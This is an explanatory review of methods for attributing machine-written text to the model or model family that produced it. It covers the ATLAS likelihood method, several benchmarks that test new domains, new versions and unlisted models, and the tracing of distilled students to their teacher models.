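Diwan and colleagues' test set would suit an experiment with people because it has 200 comments from each bot and there are classifier scores to compare with. Nobody could keep 108 bots in mind, so each reader might get ten, with 20 sample comments from each. The bots should have neutral labels such as A and B, because a reader who saw the name r/wallstreetbets could answer from general knowledge of Reddit. The reader would then attribute new comments one at a time, with the samples still in view, and random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

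Readers' accuracy would depend heavily on the choice of bots. One set of ten could cover unrelated subjects and another similar ones, such as r/science and r/askscience or r/askmen and r/askwomen. Comparing accuracy on the two sets would show how much readers rely on subject. They would probably do well on the unrelated bots and badly on the similar ones, but that is a guess.

Some readers should see real comments from the same ten forums instead of the bots' comments. Comparing the two groups' results would show whether fine-tuning lost any of the differences between forums that people notice.

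A few details would need care:

- Sample and test comments should come from different threads, or readers could match them by the post they reply to.
- All comments should date from before 12 January 2020, when one shared model replaced the separate fine-tunes.
- The classifier should also have a run with only 20 training comments per bot, since Diwan and colleagues gave it 800.
- Some comments could come from an eleventh bot, with "none of these" as a possible answer, to test an open set.

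About 400 independent judgements would measure accuracy to within 5 percentage points. One person's answers aren't independent, so it would be safer to have 40 readers judge 20 comments each. Short sessions would also help, because Loth and colleagues found that accuracy declined after about 30 passages. Readers should have a reason to try, too. In Dugan and colleagues' game, students who got detailed instructions and course credit for points improved with practice, while those who got credit just for playing did not.

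### Reading a passage and questioning a model

The teams that traced fine-tunes by hand in the 2022 contest could test a suspicion by sending the model another prompt, but a reader who suspects that a comment came from the r/science bot has only the text of the comment to judge by.

Prompts far from the fine-tuning subjects suit a search for the parent model, but prompts close to those subjects would make more sense for finding out which fine-tune wrote a comment, because fine-tunes of the same parent should differ most there.

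Someone investigating a suspicious comment may have access to the models that could have written it. The investigator could give each model the post that the comment answered, collect 50 replies from each, and look for the closest match. Because the replies would be on the same subject as the comment, small differences in style might be easier to see than with a fixed set of examples. If the investigator has the models' files, computing the probability that each model gives to the comment is simpler. Reading replies is more useful when a model's owner lets people send prompts but keeps the probabilities private.

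## New models and new kinds of text, 2023 to 2026

In nearly all the experiments so far, a classifier's test texts came from the same models and kind of writing as its training texts. An investigator will seldom have such well-matched examples. A classifier trained on news articles may have to attribute a patent (a change of domain), or the developer may have replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 since the classifier was trained (a change of version). Both can happen together. The text may also come from a model that isn't among the classifier's candidates, in which case any name the classifier gives is wrong.

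Early evidence suggested that new domains hurt attribution more than new model versions. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) compared how often models use certain parts of speech, phrase types, names and common words. OpenAI's davinci had a different profile in each of two text collections, while models of the same family mostly had similar profiles. But the models within those families differed mostly in size rather than age. In later tests with successive releases, new versions hurt attribution much more than new domains did.

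### How ATLAS works

Most attribution classifiers read a text and output a name. In October 2026, a team at the Korean university KAIST described a different approach, called ATLAS, in *Who's Behind the Text?*. ATLAS trains a rough imitation of each candidate family and compares the probabilities that the imitations give to the text. It works in four steps:

1. It starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, and leaves those parameters fixed.
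2. For each family, it adds a learned marker in front of the text and a small set of extra parameters called an adapter. The adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ to $W + B_k A$, where all families share $A$ and each family $k$ has its own $B_k$. For five families, the additions come to 25 million parameters, or 0.33% of the model.
3. It trains each family's additions to predict that family's texts, one token at a time. Nothing in this training rewards telling the families apart.
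4. To attribute a new text, it runs the text through the model once per family and records the probability of every token.

The last step leaves the question of how to combine the tokens. Multiplying their probabilities is the obvious way, but a few tokens with extreme values can then outweigh all the others. ATLAS therefore limits what one token can contribute, which the researchers call clipping. If $p_k(y_t)$ is the probability that the imitation of family $k$ gives to token $t$, the family's score for that token is

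$$r_{k,t}^{(T)} = \prod_{j \neq k} \min\left(\frac{p_k(y_t)}{p_j(y_t)},\, 1\right)^{1/T}$$

A family scores 1 on a token if it gives that token the highest probability of any family, and its score drops the further its probability is below the highest. A larger $T$ reduces this penalty. ATLAS averages each family's scores over all tokens and over $T$ = 1, 2, 4 and 8, then attributes the text to the family with the highest average.

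Suppose a text has ten tokens and two candidates, A and B. A gives nine of the tokens 1.5 times the probability that B does, but B gives the tenth 1,000 times the probability that A does, perhaps because it is a name missing from A's training texts. Multiplying the probabilities favours B by about 26 to 1. With clipping, the tenth token can lower A's score by no more than a tenth, and A scores higher, 0.92 to 0.85.

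### New domains and new versions

The same team built a benchmark, MAABench, to test changes of domain and version separately and together. It has 228,520 texts of roughly 90 to 220 words from five model families. For each family, the researchers trained the classifiers on only one version and kept three later versions for testing.

| Family | Version in training | Later versions, for testing only |
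|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-terra |
| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash |
| Mistral | Small (2501) | Small 3.1, Small 3.2, Small (2603) |
| Llama | 3 (70B) | 3.1 (70B), 3.3 (70B), 4 Scout |

The training texts were news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews, about 30,000 from each family. The new domains were patent abstracts and forum questions. Every family received the same prompts, so subject matter could not reveal the source. The standing instructions also changed for the new domains, for example by telling the model to write as a patent specialist, so the domain test varies both the prompting and the kind of text.

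They compared ATLAS with nine other methods. The strongest of these were encoders built on a Qwen model of the same size, including the classifier Sun and colleagues had used on chatbots, listed here as Idiosyncrasies. Chance is 20%.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best rival | Which rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains and versions | 99.7% | 99.6% | DA-MTL |
| New domains | 98.0% | 95.3% | DA-MTL |
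| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% | Idiosyncrasies |
| New domains and new versions | 74.3% | 65.3% | Idiosyncrasies |

In familiar conditions there was nothing left to improve. ATLAS's score fell by less than 2 points on a new domain and by 15 on a new version. When both were new, it fell by 25 points, more than the two separate losses combined. These are averages over three training runs, which differed by at most half a point for ATLAS, so its lead is not due to chance.

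With both changes at once, ATLAS attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, but it still correctly attributed more than 92% of Claude's own. Every family had the same number of test texts, so even if ATLAS had identified all of Claude's, at most 57% of its attributions to Claude could have been correct. Such an attribution would therefore be weak evidence for accusing someone of using Claude.

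Accuracy also fell with each later version for both ATLAS and OTBDetector, a competing encoder-based method. ATLAS was more accurate on all of them except the newest GPT, where the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other. The 84.3% is an average over three versions, each further from the one used for training, and a classifier's accuracy should keep falling without retraining.

Telling machine text from human text was much less fragile. The same kind of model, used for detection, still caught 97% of machine texts under both changes while flagging 1% of human ones. The newer versions' text differed from that of their predecessors but was no closer to human writing.

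### Why likelihoods worked this time

Diwan and colleagues had already tried comparing likelihoods in 2021, when they fine-tuned substitutes for five of their bots, but they reached only 33%. Some of the difference must come from the details of ATLAS, which the KAIST team tested by removing them one at a time. The next table shows the results of that test alongside the rivals' scores for the same amount of training text, 10,000 texts per family.

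| Method | New versions | New domains and versions |
|---|---|---|
| Best rival | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| Likelihoods, one adapter for all families | 76.1% | 66.1% |
| Likelihoods, partly separate adapters | 78.2% | 67.0% |
| The same, with clipping | 82.8% | 72.1% |

In the second row, families differed only in the learned marker, yet likelihoods beat the best rival by 7 points on new versions. With both changes at once, that lead was only about 2 points, and most of ATLAS's advantage came from clipping. This makes sense if a new version differs from the old one mainly by using some words much more or much less often. Those words would produce extreme likelihood ratios, and clipping keeps them from determining the attribution.

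ATLAS still scores well on new versions with a small model or little training text. Built on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, it scored 78.3%, higher than any competing method scored with 7 billion. With the full-sized model and only 1,000 texts per family, about four times as many as each 2021 substitute had, it scored 80.1%.

ATLAS avoids two flaws of the 2021 trial. It compares the probabilities that each candidate assigns to the same word, whereas Diwan and colleagues reduced them to averages and rank counts. MAABench includes five methods that use such summary statistics, and the best of them, Sniffer, reached 76.0% in familiar conditions and 52.0% on new versions. ATLAS also has no second classifier, which could be misled by inflated probabilities on training texts.

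All of ATLAS's imitations share one base model, so they all give a repetitive or predictable passage a high probability, and the ratios cancel this out. Foley and colleagues compared perplexities under ten unrelated base models without this correction, and got one match in ten.

However, ATLAS's task was also easier, because five companies' chat models differ in nearly every way, while the five bots shared a base model and a training procedure. Huang, Murakami and Grieve succeeded with one small GPT-2 per blogger, which suggests that the main problem with the 2021 trial was its design, but nobody has run ATLAS on fine-tunes of one model.

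### Classifiers trained on news alone

MAABench's classifiers had trained on four kinds of text, which may be why new domains seemed to hurt their performance so little. For *OpenTuringBench*, which used only one kind of text, La Cava and Tagarelli gave seven open models, with 3.8 to 10.7 billion parameters, headlines from the news site HuffPost and collected 289,982 articles. They set the temperature to 0.01, so that a model nearly always took its most probable word.

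OTBDetector fine-tunes an encoder to place texts from the same source close together, then attributes a new text to the source whose average position is nearest. When choosing among the seven models and human journalists, it had an F1 of 0.997 on news but only 0.51 on essays.

The KAIST researchers repeated these tests without the human class, so chance is 14%.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best rival |
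|---|---|---|
| News, as in training | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| News at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.0 | 89.7% | 84.4% |
| News, with larger versions of two models | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| News that each model had rewritten | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Human articles that a model revised or continued | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Essays | 95.7% | 62.2% |

The gap is 33 points on essays, compared with fewer than 3 on MAABench's new domains. The most likely reason is the variety of the training texts. A classifier trained only on news can't separate a model's general patterns from those that appear only when it writes news. Training on reviews and abstracts as well lets the classifier discard patterns that don't recur. ATLAS apparently depends less on such variety, although the two benchmarks also differ in their models, prompts and text lengths.

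The temperature result fits what Munir and colleagues found with GPT-2 in 2021. A classifier trained on nearly deterministic text had trouble with text from ordinary sampling, and in the original experiments OTBDetector's score fell from 0.983 at temperature 0.7 to 0.838 at 1.0.

Every method performed poorly on text written partly by humans and partly by models. The best F1 in the original experiments was 0.29 when models revised human articles and 0.15 when they continued them. Much machine-assisted writing is presumably mixed in this way, so high scores on purely generated text are weak evidence that the methods would work on it.

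### Larger models and later ones

In the test with larger models, La Cava and Tagarelli replaced Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) with versions of about 70 billion parameters. This changed only a quarter of the texts, and OTBDetector's overall recall fell by 0.2 points. If its recall on the other sources stayed the same, it still recognised about 99% of the texts from the larger models.

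Models of different sizes in the same release share most of their training data and much of their post-training. Sun and colleagues had trouble telling sizes of Qwen2.5 apart, but the same similarity helps when the goal is only to identify the model family. Successive releases may be less alike, because a developer may change the data and the post-training each time.

Results for program code are much worse than those for prose. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains two million programs by people and by 77 models from 11 families. The best classifier had a macro F1 of 0.33 at attributing each program to a person or to one of the 11 families, compared with 0.06 for guessing. The average score across all the classifiers tested was 0.15 for models seen in training and 0.05 for unseen models from the same families.

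The best classifier mistook more than half of Gemini's programs for those of Gemma, a family of open models that Google also makes. Programming languages allow less choice of words than English, so these scores probably understate how well prose can be attributed. The mistakes also show how arbitrary the borders of a "family" can be, since the same answers would have counted as correct if Google had released Gemma under Gemini's name.

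### Whole books

Shetty and colleagues tested changes of domain and unlisted models on much longer texts. Their GhostWriteBench, from March 2026, has 325 books averaging about 49,000 words. They were written by ten models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet, two versions of Gemini and several Chinese models. For each book, the model wrote an outline and then the text, one segment at a time, with a running summary to keep the plot consistent.

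For the domain test, Shetty and colleagues kept some of each model's genres out of training. For the test on unlisted models, they removed one model at a time from the training set and tested the classifiers on its books. A classifier could give no answer when its confidence was below a threshold. This counted as correct for a book by the removed model and as an error for any other book.

The same paper also introduced a method called TRACE, which runs the new book through the smallest GPT-2 and records the entropy of the model's prediction at each token. It then plots each token's entropy against the previous token's, which gives a two-dimensional map of how the text moves between predictable and unpredictable passages. TRACE attributes the book to the model whose training books have the most similar map.

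The table shows macro F1 when there were at least ten training books per model. TRACE appears twice because Shetty and colleagues tried two ways of comparing the maps.

| Method | Familiar genres | New genres | Unlisted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, without the order of tokens | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Counts of short strings | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| DeTeCtive, a contrastive encoder | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
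| TRACE, distance between maps | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TRACE, angles between surfaces | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

The better methods scored 4 to 14 points lower on new genres. Unlisted models were a far more serious problem, and the best score, TRACE's 0.58, is poor for books of this length. The order of the methods in the last column is uncertain because scores varied widely between the three random splits. The standard deviation was 0.20 for TRACE and 0.35 for the string counts, which scored 0.28.

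A threshold can also improve results on unlisted models while worsening them on listed ones. With only three to five training books per model, a classifier based on word ranks scored 0.40 on unlisted models and 0 on everything else. A method's score in the last column is therefore of little use without its scores in the other two columns.

Some wrong attributions still named the right model family. When Shetty and colleagues gave credit for these, for example GPT-5.1 for a book by the unlisted GPT-4.1, the scores of BERT and DeTeCtive rose. These classifiers had detected a resemblance but had no way to mark it as less than a match. By contrast, TRACE always recognised that books by ten human authors came from none of the listed models. Unlisted models are harder to reject because they resemble the listed ones much more than a person does.

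TRACE also shows that word-probability features can identify models after all, if the method keeps them in order and the text is long enough. TRACE needs about 10,000 tokens, more than 130 times the length of the longest comment in the 2021 study of 108 bots.

Six months later, *MULTIGHOSTBENCH* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) applied the same design to 928 books by five models in English, German, Italian, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. No method was best throughout. String counts had done badly on unlisted models in the English benchmark, but here they were the best method for such models in five of the six languages when training books were plentiful.

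After training on Italian books, the multilingual encoder XLM-RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.956 on new Italian books in familiar genres, 0.981 on Spanish books in familiar genres, and 0.676 on Italian books in new genres. Changing the genre hurt performance more than changing the language. The encoder must have relied on something other than Italian words, perhaps the way each model builds a scene or an argument, which would carry over to Spanish but not to a different genre.

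Other pairs of languages worked less well. Encoders trained on Russian averaged 0.410 on the other five languages, and the score for those trained on Chinese fell from 0.823 to 0.629 when Greco and colleagues added more books to the training data. They suspect that the extra books led the encoder to learn patterns specific to one language. More training also made XLM-RoBERTa worse at rejecting unlisted models in Italian, Chinese and English, possibly because it became overconfident. String counts, simple word-probability measures and TRACE scored close to zero in most tests across languages.

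Each language had only 52 to 61 test books, split between familiar and new genres, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. The fall from 0.956 to 0.676 is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one language and perhaps a few dozen books.

### Distilled models and their teachers

If a distilled model (the student) inherits traits from the model that generated its training texts (the teacher), attribution might identify the teacher. The KAIST team tested this on six published students whose developers had named the teacher.

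They trained ATLAS on GPT, Claude and Gemini only and had each student answer about 2,000 of MAABench's prompts. For each text, they subtracted the unmodified Qwen model's log-likelihood from that of each imitation. They rescaled the results using texts from Mistral and Llama, so that an imitation that fits all machine text well would not be chosen every time. ATLAS rejected a text if no imitation explained it better than the unmodified model. The shares in the table include texts that ATLAS would have rejected.

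| Student's base model | Teacher | Share attributed to GPT | To Claude | To Gemini | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | **93.6%** | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 | **87.3%** | 11.9% | 0.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8% | **92.9%** | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 23.0% | **76.4%** | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 10.6% | **76.0%** | 0.6% |
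| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 6.1% | **63.3%** | 1.5% |

ATLAS matched all six students to the right teacher's family, which would happen by luck once in 729 tries. GPT's two students both resembled it despite having different base models. The first and last rows are the most useful for studying fine-tunes, because both students started as Qwen3-8B. After training, one wrote like GPT and the other more like Gemini, and ATLAS matched them without any earlier text from either student.

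The base model's mark may still have been present. Neither Qwen nor Llama was among the candidates, so ATLAS could not attribute a text to Qwen, however closely it resembled Qwen's. Sun and colleagues could still tell Llama from Gemma slightly more often than chance after tuning both on ChatGPT's responses. Adding Qwen and Llama as candidates would show how much of the base remains in these six models. Scores for the base models before distillation would also help, since some may already have resembled GPT.

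The researchers then applied the same method to twelve models with no published teacher. ATLAS attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT and 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's to Claude. The team presents these figures as evidence of resemblance, not of distillation. Caution is warranted because ATLAS also mistook many texts from newer Gemini models for Claude's on MAABench.

The family that a model's texts most resemble can also change from one release to the next. MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts were attributed to Claude in 93.8% of cases, but those of its successor, M3, were attributed to GPT in 56.4%. DeepSeek-V3.2's texts were split fairly evenly among the three families, while V4-Pro's were attributed heavily to GPT. Such changes may help explain why classifiers fail to recognize new versions.

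### Texts from models on no list

ATLAS's rejection rule worked on some outside models and failed on others. It rejected 68% of texts from Falcon3-7B and 75% from Granite-3.0-8B, two small models with no known connection to the three families. But it rejected only 0.2% of texts from Grok-4.7 and attributed 92% to GPT. The rule measures whether a text resembles a candidate's output more than plain Qwen's, and text from another modern chatbot usually does.

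Diwan and colleagues' abstaining classifier from 2021 had 87% precision and 27% recall, but every text it was given came from one of its 108 candidate models. At that precision and recall, it would name a source for about 310 of 1,000 texts from listed models and be right about 270 times. If 1,000 texts from unlisted models were added and it named a source for them equally often, it would give another 310 answers, all wrong. Its precision would then fall to about 44% (270 of 620).

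The number of texts from unlisted models is a guess, and so is the rate at which the classifier attributes them to a listed model. The table shows precision for other values, with the number of texts from listed models kept at 1,000.

| Texts from unlisted models | Names a source for 10% of them | For 31% | For 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 250 | 81% | 70% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 44% | 30% |
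| 9,000 | 22% | 9% | 5% |

The rate might be lower than 31% if unfamiliar text tends to produce near ties, which the gap statistic detects. It could also be much higher. For example, text from a fine-tune trained on another share-trading forum would probably resemble the r/wallstreetbets bot's output so closely that there would be no near tie to detect. Because anyone can make a fine-tune in an afternoon, the bottom row may be closer to an investigator's situation than the top row.

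Raising the threshold can't solve this alone, because it also removes correct answers. An investigator would do better to narrow the list first by other means, such as finding out which models a suspect had downloaded.

### From chat models to sibling fine-tunes

In all these benchmarks, the task is to identify the model or family of models that produced a text, and most of the candidates come from different developers. None includes a large group of fine-tunes of the same base model, so ATLAS's 98% on new domains doesn't indicate how well text could be traced to one of the 108 bots. The ATLAS texts were also longer than the bots' comments, which Diwan and colleagues cut off at 75 tokens.

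A few results come closer to the problem because they involve models with a shared base. Two of the seven models in *OpenTuringBench*, NeuralChat and Mistral 7B Instruct, have the same base architecture from Mistral. OTBDetector distinguished them, since its accuracy was nearly perfect and guessing between the two would have limited it to about 88%. But NeuralChat's articles were about 100 words longer on average, and both models wrote at almost zero temperature, which makes habits easy to spot. Together with the results for the two students built on Qwen3-8B, this suggests that models with the same base are easy to separate when their tuning data differ enough, but it doesn't show whether they can be separated when their tuning data are similar.

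The methods may carry over better than the scores do. Using one adapter per fine-tune takes relatively few parameters. Each $B_k$ in ATLAS has 3.7 million, so 108 of them would need about 400 million, whereas Diwan and colleagues decided they didn't have the resources for 108 pairs of complete models. Training on several kinds of prompt should also help, since it lets a classifier ignore patterns that appear in only one setting.

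The bots' forum could provide data for most of the missing tests. To test unlisted sources, researchers could train the classifier on 98 of the bots and count how often it attributes comments by the other ten to one of those 98. This would measure the rate now assumed to be 31%. To test a new domain, they could train a classifier on single-bot threads and apply it to mixed threads.

In January 2020, one shared GPT-2 replaced the bots' separate fine-tunes, but the bots kept their names. A classifier trained on earlier comments could be tested on whether it can name the bots behind later ones. If it did nearly as well as before, it would have been recognising the subreddits all along rather than the fine-tunes, since the later comments all came from one model.
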